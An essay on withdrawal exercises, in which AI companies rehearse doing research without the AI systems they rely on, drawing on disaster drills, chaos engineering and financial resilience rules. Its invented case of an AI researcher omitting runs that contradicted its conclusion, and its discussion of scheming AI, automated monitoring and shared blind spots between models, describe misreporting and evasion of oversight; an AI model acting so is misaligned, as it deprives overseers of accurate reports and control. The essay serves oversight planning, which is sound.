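# Rehearsing and Measuring an Organization's Ability to Withdraw Trust from AI Systems That Do Its Research

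## What it means to rely on AI researchers and to stop relying on them

Companies that build advanced AI systems now have those systems do much of their research, including research on whether the systems are safe. A withdrawal exercise is a planned period in which such a company does real or realistic research without the AI it normally relies on, to see how good the unaided work is and how long it takes to rebuild any lost capacity. The proposal is new and is modeled on the disaster drills that banks and computing companies hold. Much of the relevant evidence comes from other professions.

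In an invented case, eight people at an AI company study whether its next model deceives users. An AI system writes their experiment code, runs the experiments overnight and drafts the reports, and a second copy of the same system reviews the code. The people choose the questions and read the reports. One day, someone compares a report with the raw logs and finds that the AI left out a batch of runs that contradicted its conclusion. The omission may be a bug, but it is also the kind of behavior the team exists to catch, and the reviewing copy did not flag it.

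On Monday morning, someone on the team has to rerun the suspect experiment on a pipeline that the AI mostly wrote, and someone has to go back through a year of the AI's results and decide which still stand. Meanwhile, the release date for the next model has not changed. If two of the eight team members can do this work by hand, even slowly, the team has a real choice about whether to keep relying on the AI. Otherwise, they will probably find reasons to think the problem was a bug.

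The AI in this story is an AI researcher, meaning an AI system that does research, and the eight people are human researchers. Their field is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to find out whether they do. Deference means relying on an AI's work or judgment without being able to check it fully. The team deferred every time it read a report without reading the logs. Withdrawal of trust is a decision to stop relying on an AI's new work, and possibly on its past work, because the work may be wrong or the AI may be misaligned (pursuing something its developers did not intend). The team can withdraw trust without knowing which is true. Fallback capacity is the people, skills, tools and records that let an organization do the necessary work without the trusted AI.

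The case for exercises is that a right to withdraw trust is of little use if nobody can do the work afterwards, and a company cannot tell from its staff list whether anybody can. A research engineer may not have debugged a training run alone for a year. Asking her whether she still could would not settle the question, because she would be judging a skill she no longer uses. The proposal is therefore to have staff periodically try the work without the AI while everyone still trusts it, when a poor result would do little harm. The need to withdraw trust for real might arise at short notice. OpenAI paused some of its training work in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

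### Trust, decisions and degrees of deference

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, distinguishes handing off trust to an AI from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put the AI in a position where it could seriously harm them if it chose to, and count on it not to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides on its own, or when a person still signs off but in practice approves whatever the AI recommends.

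People can hand off trust and decisions to an AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code, knowing that it could plant a security hole she would never notice, has handed off trust. If she also stops choosing the program's structure and accepts every suggestion that is not plainly absurd, she has handed off decisions as well. Kokotajlo's large-scale examples come from a fictional scenario about the next few years. In one, thousands of copies of an AI help secure a company's network while they design the company's next AI. In another, a human committee keeps formal authority over a far more capable AI. The committee raises objections, hears patient explanations of why those objections are mistaken, and eventually approves everything.

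An organization can trust an AI system and still be right not to rely on it. Kokotajlo compares this to a board hiring a chief executive. The board could trust a candidate who is entirely honest and willing to leave if asked, and still be right not to hire them because their priorities would take the organization somewhere the board does not want to go.

A research team needs people who still have their own views about which experiment to run next if it wants to take back decisions from an AI, and people who can inspect or redo the AI's work if it wants to withdraw trust. There is also a middle case, in which humans make every choice but base it on analyses that the AI prepared. The eight researchers were in that position. They never gave up their authority over the research agenda, but that authority would not have helped them much on Monday.

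Critics of the distinction object that it treats a gradual change as a single event. Shareholders rely on employees who could wreck the company if they all agreed to, but it sounds odd to call this a handoff. And nobody is likely to decide on a particular day to hand trust to the AI. This objection seems right, and it strengthens the case for testing on a fixed schedule. If reliance grows in small steps, no single step will prompt anyone to check whether the organization can still stop relying on the AI.

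In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe a range of reliance on AI. At one end, which they call control, developers treat the AI as if it were scheming, that is, secretly working against them, and keep safeguards that would hold even then. At the other end is full deference, where developers use and trust the AI for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be badly misaligned. The AI would do virtually all the work of building its successors, manage risks from outside the company and make the strategic decisions.

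Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser extent, so deference can be partial. A company might keep weak safeguards that catch some kinds of misalignment, defer to the AI in a few areas where its work is hard to check, and have people do the work in others. It might also defer fully on some tasks and keep control of the rest. Greenblatt and Stastny expect this task-by-task arrangement to matter well before full deference does.

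Their essay also gives the best reason to doubt that fallback capacity is worth much in the long run. They think people could fill in for AIs at first, for instance on strategy, but that human labor could quickly become uncompetitive, at which point a company should move to full deference. They consider full deference probably the best strategy for developers in a great hurry, though they also say that it poses huge risks and that having more time would be much better. On this view, fallback capacity is useful during partial deference, but eventually no group of people could carry on the work at the pace events require. Even so, Redwood Research wants the AIs to stay corrigible, meaning that they keep accepting correction from some group of humans. If those humans order the AIs to stop, somebody still has to do the work or decide that it can wait.

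The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about how to automate alignment research, reserves "hand-off" for the point where humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He suggests that automation could stop short of that, with an AI running the research without waiting for anyone while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem.

How well a team could evaluate an AI's research depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes research where success means a clear number went up, research that people can judge as they judge ordinary science (does the hypothesis fit the data, is the mathematics correct), and conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking hard about the argument. Much alignment research is of the second kind, and he is fairly optimistic about checking it. He worries more about conceptual research,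 such as an argument that a training method that works on today's models will also work on much more capable ones. A team is most likely to defer to the AI on this kind of work, and it may not notice, because reading an argument and finding it convincing feels like checking it. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback. He is concerned about data for training AIs, but the same shortage limits how many people could take over from one.

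### How much of the research AI already does

Most figures on how much companies rely on AI researchers come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Each company also counts something different.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of AI involvement in its own research and development alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL3 means that the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt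 while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at a level where its Claude models either collaborate or lead, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic derived the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Anyone with a reason to distrust Claude would therefore also have a reason to distrust the 26% figure.

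"Supervises" needs qualifying in that definition, because Anthropic has automated most of the monitoring of its AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August. Mint reports that an automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and that a separate system selects roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. Staff also see the agents' work when they read results or review code, so the 50 transcripts are only part of human oversight.

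In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion. A single week is limited evidence, but it gives no sign that safety teams rely on AI less than their colleagues do.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. That ratio measures how much people use the agents, including any hours the agents spend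 on useless work.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, has estimates of how often agents succeed without help:

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October (23% in March) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
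| Writing code for the software that runs finished models | 25% |

These are also the company's own internal estimates. The variation across types of work is more useful here than the averages. If people stop practicing what agents do well, a company's fallback capacity would decline in monitoring long before it did in writing inference code. This is a guess that an exercise could test.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI found that traffic had fallen on an internal channel where researchers used to ask colleagues for help with technical faults, and one team reportedly closed its human-staffed support sessions. Researchers seem to be asking agents instead. People also learn from each other how to find faults in sessions like those, so a company that withdrew trust from its agents would want to bring them back.

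In the same update, OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is the closest these reports come to an estimate of what teams would lose by giving up AI agents, but it relies on researchers' beliefs about their own dependence, which can be inaccurate. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave those answers very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's.

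For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Staff said the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, with fully autonomous work still contributing less. This is the closest thing to an outside check on any of these numbers, but it is seriously limited because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

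Self-reports can also be too low. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

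Only one of these figures is about people: OpenAI recorded 77% more human workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, through hiring and internal transfers. That increase is a good start, but some of the new people may never have done the job without agents. The other figures measure what the AI does, so a company where Claude leads 26% of the research would have the same index whether its fallback capacity was excellent or almost nonexistent.

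### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described an older form of this worry in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She observed that designers automate a process because they consider human operators slow and unreliable, then leave those same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a sense of what state the process is in, which operators get from running it. An experienced operator who has spent the last few years watching a screen may therefore be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Because the alarm means something has already gone wrong, the job at that moment is also harder than the one the machine took over. Monitoring is no easier. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does it faster, the operator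 can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, which is still a fair description of deference forty years later.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulators if that was impossible. A withdrawal exercise is essentially the same idea. However, she drew on process control and aviation, and she gave no estimate of how fast research skills fade. The plant operators also had an advantage over the eight researchers because they had once run the plant by hand, while nobody on the research team had ever run the AI's pipeline.

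She also noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to do the work manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Senior researchers at AI companies in 2026 mostly learned to run experiments before agents could do it for them. An exercise held now would benefit from their experience, so a company could not assume that the people it hired this year would achieve the same result.

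## How disaster-recovery drills, chaos engineering and resilience tests work

Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control briefly each shift. Banks and computing companies hold comparable rehearsals, mostly to prepare for losing machines or buildings. Anyone designing a withdrawal exercise can borrow from three of their traditions. In disaster recovery, a company practices restoring its systems after an event such as a fire or power cut. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. Operational resilience comes from financial regulators, who make firms show that customers would keep getting essential services through a crisis. Nobody designed these for research, and nearly all the evidence on how they work comes from software companies and finance.

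### Recovery objectives

Before a disaster, a company has to decide how quickly it needs each system back and how much data it can tolerate losing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry for each decision. *RTO* defines the recovery time objective as how long a system's components can stay in recovery before the organization's mission suffers. *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which the organization must recover its data. Both definitions come from Swanson, Bowen and colleagues' *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010).

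Suppose an online shop backs up its orders every midnight, and its database fails at three in the afternoon. With a recovery time objective of four hours, staff must have the database running by seven. The shop has also set its recovery point objective at the previous midnight, which means it accepts that it may lose fifteen hours of orders. If it could not tolerate that loss, it would have to back up more often.

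The eight researchers who caught their AI leaving out results would also have to decide how many weeks they could go without a working test of the next model, and how far back they had to go to find results they still believed. Dating the last reliable results would be harder for them than for the shop, which knows exactly when its database failed.

Swanson's *NIST SP 800-34, Revision 1* bases the type of exercise on the harm that a system's failure would do. For a low-impact system, a yearly tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, is enough. For a moderate-impact system, staff should restore something real each year, such as a server or a backup tape. For a high-impact system, they should recover the whole system to a known state and get to know the alternate site they would work from.

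An AI company could spend an afternoon on a tabletop exercise in withdrawing trust, and this would be a sensible first step. But like asking the research engineer whether she could still debug a training run, the exercise would show what people think they can do without testing it.

The 2010 revision of the guide also added a formal end to recovery. Staff check the data, test that the system works, and then declare the recovery over. The declaration marks the end of the recovery time, which they can then compare with the objective. Without a rule like this, a research team could consider itself recovered on the day its first script ran, weeks before it had a result that anyone would act on.

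### Google's DiRT program

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, started Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. At first, engineers role-played their response to a catastrophe. By 2012, when Kripa Krishnan published *Weathering the Unexpected*, DiRT was an annual, companywide event that lasted several days. Krishnan ran the program and clearly believed in it, but much of her account describes what went wrong, which makes it more credible.

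At first, Google tested only critical services that the public used directly. Every major team wrote a test for its own service. The tests had to be safe, and the disaster behind them was fictional. Krishnan admits that some of these tests were not very useful, but they got teams used to taking part. The first major outage Google tried was the loss of the main servers that manage its source code. Several critical functions turned out to depend on those servers and to have no copy elsewhere. As teams fixed these problems, Google moved on to a simulated earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area.

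To simulate an earthquake, the testing team first shut down a data center near Google's headquarters in Mountain View that housed several of the company's internal systems. Some services ran only there. A few teams kept theirs running by moving them onto their own workstations, but a real earthquake would also have hit the headquarters, so the testers disconnected it too, and those services failed. The outage also broke the systems that check people's identities, which locked most teams out of their workstations. The engineers couldn't work, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafes.

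Offices in other parts of the world should have been able to take over, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the outage had affected. Google switched its system for tracking internal approvals to another site, but it was useless there because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View. They were also the people who could have named substitutes.

Google also had a written plan for an emergency conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers. During another call, someone put the line on hold, and the others had to listen to hold music because they had no way to remove a caller.

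In a separate test, a data center had to run on its backup generators for a long time, and staff needed to buy a lot of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had documented a process for emergency spending, but they did not know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card.

A test limited to the machines would have missed many of these problems. DiRT found them partly because the organizers keep critical staff, experts in the affected area and senior leaders from taking part. If the person who understands a system is always there to fix it, an exercise mostly tests her skill. In the eight-person research team, the expert to exclude is the AI, since it wrote most of the pipeline and everyone is used to asking it how the pipeline works. The organizers might also sometimes exclude the person who knows the pipeline best, because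 she could be on leave or have left the company when the team needs her.

Breaking live systems is risky, and Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Engineers from different teams therefore review each test in advance, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. The organizers may first run a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, though the copy can differ enough from the real system to give unrealistic results. During DiRT, technical experts in a command center track all the tests and undo the test or fix the fault when something unexpected happens.

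A team that already knows its service would not survive a test can say so, and the organizers will exempt it. Krishnan calls this "prefailing". Everyone already understands the fault, so causing an outage would teach them nothing. A team that expects to pass must still take the test. The same rule would suit research well. A team could admit that nobody on it can rerun the experiments by hand, and spend the time learning how. This would also make it easier to be honest, since admitting a weakness would spare a team the disruption of demonstrating it.

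Krishnan also advises against leaving every test to the large exercise. Recovering from the loss of a data center takes many steps, and the whole process can stall if one basic service, such as the one that turns website names into network addresses, fails to switch to its backup. Teams can test that switch all year round and keep the large exercise for complicated failures that involve several teams. Similarly, an AI company might check every month that researchers can log in to the computing cluster and start a job without an agent, so that it doesn't first discover a problem during a two-week exercise.

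### Game days and Chaos Monkey

Amazon ran similar exercises before Google did. Jesse Robbins created its "game days" in 2003, drawing on the way firefighters train, according to Wikipedia's *Chaos engineering*. Amazon deliberately caused major failures at regular intervals. Robbins has said that he usually gave staff a few months' warning that a data center would go down, without telling them which one or exactly when, and then actually had the power cut. Staff used the warning to look for weak points, so the exercise was useful even before the outage.

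*The Antifragile Organization* compares game days to fire drills and explains that Netflix wanted failures to happen more often than that, so often that a real one would make no difference. Netflix's best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers while they are serving customers. It runs every hour, but only during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) states the prediction behind each shutdown, which is that losing one server should not affect how many videos Netflix serves. The owners of a service can ask for an email whenever Chaos Monkey shuts down one of their servers, but most do not.

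Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned this practice into an experimental method. They illustrate it with Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a user stopped watching. If the service fails, Netflix can start the video from the beginning, which is annoying but should not stop anyone from watching. To check this, engineers would take the following steps:

1. Define normal operation as something they can measure. Netflix uses the number of users who start a video each second, which varies predictably over the day.
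2. Predict that this number will stay about the same if the bookmark service fails.
3. Pick a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. Make every request to the bookmark service fail for one group, and leave the other alone.
4. Watch more detailed measurements during the experiment, and stop early if they show that something is wrong.
5. Compare the two groups. If both start videos at about the same rate, the engineers have more reason to trust the fallback. If not, they have found something to repair.

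Testing on only a few users limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. Chaos engineers call the possible extent of this harm the blast radius, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, makes them responsible for minimizing it. Testing a prediction while strictly limiting the blast radius is still the usual pattern, according to *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026).

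In the first step, Basiri and colleagues avoid basing their predictions on internal figures such as processor load, because users care about whether they can watch something. Lines of code per day would be a similarly poor measure of a research team, since a team could write plenty of code without the AI and still reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model deceives its users.

Basiri and colleagues suggest choosing which faults to introduce by looking at what caused past outages. Sometimes engineers have to imitate a fault because they cannot cause it. Netflix, for instance, cannot switch off an entire region of Amazon's cloud, so it redirects traffic as if the region were gone. A withdrawal exercise would also be an imitation, because staff would work as though the AI were gone and no longer trusted, while the company still had it and trusted it.

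Basiri and colleagues also recommend running experiments on the live service even when a company could build a complete copy for testing, because the copy will always differ somehow. Others may be more reluctant to do this. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what industry practitioners have written about chaos engineering, found that they discussed defining normal operation and forming a prediction more often than experimenting on live systems. What practitioners write about is only weak evidence of what companies do. An AI company would face a similar choice between setting its researchers a practice problem and having them do real work that somebody is waiting for.

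Netflix first tries a new tool of this kind in a test environment, and engineers fix whatever would have affected customers. It then runs the tool for a few months only on services whose owners have volunteered. Later it covers every service except those whose owners opt out, and it periodically encourages those owners to opt back in. Netflix also stops causing failures while dealing with a real one. The same precaution would make sense for an AI company during a security incident.

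Basiri and colleagues acknowledge that results go out of date. Netflix's engineers change the system hundreds of times a day, and each change could introduce a weakness that an earlier experiment could not have found. Netflix therefore ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and simulated the loss of an entire region once a month. AI companies also change the systems they rely on, and the people who use those systems forget some skills and learn others. A good result from last year might be weak evidence of how either would perform now.

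The method fits research less well in other respects. Netflix can detect small differences by comparing large groups of users, but at a company with thirty alignment researchers, variation between individuals would hide most of the effects it was looking for. Netflix can also automate its experiments and run them every day with little extra effort, while every day of a withdrawal exercise uses a day of people's work. A replacement server works as well as the original as soon as it starts, whereas a person taking over from an AI would be slow at first and might improve a lot over the following weeks.

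A server shutdown is also relatively easy to deal with, because everyone can tell that the server is gone. Netflix built another tool, Latency Monkey, that delays responses to imitate a service that still runs but no longer works properly. A faulty AI researcher would probably fail more like this, since it could keep producing reports on time.

Researchers have recently started using chaos engineering on AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which claims to be the first systematic attempt to do so, exposes agents to simulated faults of the kind they might meet in real use. Such tests could show a company how dependable its agents are when something around them breaks, but not how its staff would manage without them.

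### Impact tolerances

Financial regulators approach the problem from the customer's side. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), the main source here, summarizes the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority and extends them to AI. The rules require a firm to identify its important business services, such as making payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or deepest disruption it can accept. The firm must also work out which people, systems and suppliers each service depends on, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

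A bank might decide, for example, that customers can go no more than six hours without making payments, and then test whether it could stay within that limit if its main data center flooded on payday. The limit is an impact tolerance, which applies to the service customers receive, while a recovery time objective applies to a system. A firm can meet one and miss the other. The bank might have its servers running within two hours and still make no payments that day because nobody with the authority to release them could log in.

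British firms have had to meet the rules in full since 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Shelby describes as a parallel discipline, has applied since January of that year. It requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, classify and report incidents, test their resilience and control risks from outside suppliers. An AI system that supports a financial service falls under both regimes.

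These rules would not make an AI company rehearse doing its research without AI. Britain can also designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", and Shelby reports that major AI providers are expected to be on the list. Even then, regulators would presumably be concerned with the services these providers sell to banks. An AI company that wanted an impact tolerance for its safety research would have to set one itself.

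### Shelby's framework for AI

Shelby's starting point is that most rules on AI ask whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, and that a system can be all of these and still leave a firm helpless when it is gone. He proposes that firms first list the AI systems behind each important service, including those hidden in products they bought from someone else. They then sort each one by how critical it is and how easily they could do without it. A firm might be able to switch to another model, or fall back on something slower such as manual work, or have no workable alternative at all. The result is four tiers:

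| Tier | The firm's reliance on the AI | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable alternative | Inform the board, plan for losing the AI, and try to make it replaceable |
| 2 | Critical, but the firm could replace it or fall back on something else | Set a tolerance for working without it, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Not critical, with no workable alternative | Contain it, and watch that it does not become critical |
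| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Monitor it as usual |

The eight researchers' AI is critical to their work. It would belong in tier 2 if two of them could do that work by hand, and in tier 1 if none of them could. They do not know which is true and will not find out by filling in the table. Shelby's framework also gives credit for switching to another company's model, which makes sense for a bank whose supplier has gone offline. A withdrawal exercise is stricter because the researchers must work unaided, without any equivalent substitute.

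Shelby also wants impact tolerances to include a minimum level of correctness. A time limit of six hours only makes sense if everyone can see when the service has stopped, and AI can keep running while giving wrong answers. Firms would check the AI's output against cases where they know the answer, and switch to the fallback when correctness drops below the minimum.

The framework's treatment of fallbacks bears most directly on research. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but he counts it only if the firm has enough people to do the work, they can still do it without the AI, and they practice often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has let the manual process decay, he calls the fallback fictional and would move the AI to tier 1, regardless of its tier in the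 official register.

In one of Shelby's illustrations, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions but keeps a contact center with enough staff to handle the calls without it. Once the assistant is working well, the firm is tempted to save money by shrinking the contact center. Each cut looks reasonable, but eventually the remaining staff are too few to handle the calls without the assistant. In another illustration, a firm replaces the fixed rules it used to check transactions with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the rules, which leaves it with no fallback. An AI company could do either with its research staff without firing anyone, if it stopped hiring people who know how to run experiments by hand or let those it has spend all their time directing agents.

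Shelby's examples are invented, and he offers no data on how many firms have fictional fallbacks or whether rehearsal prevents them. He also acknowledges that he sorts them into tiers by judgment. His claim about fallbacks is still convincing, partly because Google's experience supports it. Google had documented its emergency call and its emergency spending process, but almost nobody could use either one when it was first tested.

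### What carries over to research

The most useful lesson from DiRT is that an exercise should cover the whole process, including approvals and access. Timing two researchers while they analyze a tidy dataset without AI would test only that analysis. After a real withdrawal, they would also need computing time, and the person who allocates it might have handed that job to an agent. The passwords might belong to the agent's account, and the instructions for running the pipeline might exist only as explanations the AI gives when asked. Someone with the authority to delay the release would then have to accept the researchers' result, when every earlier report had come from the AI system.

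The company should also decide what counts as good enough before the test starts. Chaos engineers make their prediction before they cause the fault, and regulated firms set their tolerance before the test. The eight researchers could write down, for example, that within three weeks two people must have rerun the suspect experiment and be able to defend the result to whoever approves the release. The deadline should come from the release schedule, or from how long the company could safely leave the question open. If it came from what the staff thought they could manage, they would probably meet it, but the company would not know whether they had been fast enough. Setting the standard afterwards would be worse, because almost any result can seem acceptable to people who want to get back to their normal work.

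Finally, somebody has to fix the problems an exercise finds. Krishnan considers tests almost worthless otherwise. The emergency call shows why a company should then repeat the test. Google learned about the limit of 40 callers only because so many more people had found the plan. Some repairs in research would be simple, such as moving a password or writing down how to start a training run, but others would take much longer. If an exercise showed that nobody on the team could debug a training run without the AI, the company would have to hire someone who could or give its own people months of practice, and it would still rely on the AI in the meantime.

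## Why losing trust in an AI differs from losing access to it

Google's earthquake exercise and the banks' resilience tests mostly prepare people for losing something they rely on. The work a data center did before losing power is still good. But when an organization stops trusting an AI, the AI may still be running, and some of its earlier work may be wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mentions in passing that organizations need ways to continue when AI systems become "unavailable or unsafe", but a team that is ready for an unavailable AI may be badly prepared for an unsafe one.

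An organization can face three distinct conditions. Under absence, the AI is unavailable but nobody doubts its past work. Under distrust of new work, people reject whatever the AI has produced since a certain date and keep what came before. Under doubt about past work, they can no longer assume that anything the AI made is sound. An ordinary outage drill tests only absence.

### One team under three conditions

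Suppose the eight researchers have a monitoring tool, a dataset and twelve research conclusions, all produced by their AI. The tool is ordinary code that scans a model's answers for signs of deception, and it runs without the AI. The dataset is 4,000 conversations that the AI labeled honest or deceptive. The team must run four more experiments before the next release, which is eight weeks away. Two people can run experiments by hand, and each experiment takes three person-weeks. The numbers are invented.

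If the AI is merely unavailable, the team still has everything on the list. The new experiments take twelve person-weeks, so two people finish them in six weeks and meet the deadline.

Now suppose the company switched to an updated version of the AI on September 1, and only the new version leaves out runs. The team goes back to the old version and keeps the dataset, which the old version finished in the spring. Three of the twelve conclusions date from after the switch, and rerunning the experiments behind them takes two person-weeks each. The total is now eighteen person-weeks, and the team misses the deadline by a week.

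Finally, suppose someone finds missing runs in a report from last year. The team can keep two of the twelve conclusions because a person once reproduced them by hand. It has to redo the work behind the other ten, which takes twenty person-weeks. Someone also has to read the tool's code and test it on conversations that people have labeled, which takes three more. Two people each reread a random sample of 400 labels from the dataset, at six minutes a label, which takes another two person-weeks in total.

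| | Absence | Distrust of new work | Doubt about past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | Usable | Usable in its August version | Unusable until checked |
| Dataset | Usable | Usable | Unusable until checked |
| Usable conclusions | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| New experiments (person-weeks) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rechecking (person-weeks) | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| Time for two people | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 18.5 weeks |

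This team would pass an outage drill with two weeks to spare. But if its past work came into doubt, it would need more than twice the time it had, and two-thirds of the effort would go into checking which of its earlier results it could still rely on.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they cover only the case where the dataset turns out to be fine. If the sample contained many errors, relabeling all 4,000 conversations would take one reader ten weeks, and any experiment that used the labels would have to wait. Even a clean sample would leave some doubt. If the team found no errors in 400 labels, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of all the labels are wrong (three divided by the sample size is the usual approximation). That is reassuring if the AI made its mistakes at random, but if it had mislabeled ten particular conversations that a conclusion depended on,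 a random tenth of the dataset would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

The team could have shortened the list in advance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every result in the field as provisional until other teams have tried hard to break it. That would take a lot of work, and it would help here only if the other teams had not used the same AI. Otherwise their replications would be in doubt too.

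### Failures that nobody notices

The team in the example knew that something was wrong. But an AI, unlike a server that goes down, can fail while still answering promptly and in the right format. Engineers call a component that is neither working nor clearly broken a grey failure, and Shelby argues that for AI this is the normal case. His example is a model that scores loan applications for a firm that is gradually moving into a new group of customers. The model's decisions get steadily worse, but the firm never records an outage because the model still scores every application on time.

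Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025, and sent some requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more bugs appeared in late August. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until near the end of the month. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on September 4. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

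Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding product in March and April 2026. Again, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced it at first.

These were ordinary bugs in a commercial service, so they are only indirect evidence about AI researchers. Still, they should have been relatively easy to detect, because they involved no deception and a great many users could complain. An AI researcher's reports might have only eight readers. Research code can also fail without any visible sign. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that it may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm.

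The longer a fault in the AI goes unnoticed, the more conclusions the team has to recheck. If the AI produces one conclusion a month and nobody notices the fault for half a year, that adds six conclusions, or twelve person-weeks of work at the rate above. Recovery time measured from when the team withdraws trust leaves out those six months.

A fault can also be hard to confirm afterward. With one of the bugs Anthropic found in 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the eight researchers asked their AI to repeat a suspect analysis and it included every run this time, they would learn little about what it did last year.

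### Substitute models and spare people

Switching to another model is enough for a company that has only lost access to its AI, but a company that has stopped trusting its AI also has to ask whether the substitute has the same fault.

Some evidence suggests that different AI models may share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that had the same developer or underlying architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. People are likely to rely more on one AI to check another just as the two become more likely to miss the same things.

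*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation on this measure.

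None of these studies tested whether models share a tendency to hide inconvenient results, but they suggest that a newer version of the same AI would be a poor choice to recheck the twelve conclusions. A model from another company would be better and would probably catch some errors, but the team should not count its agreement as a fully independent opinion.

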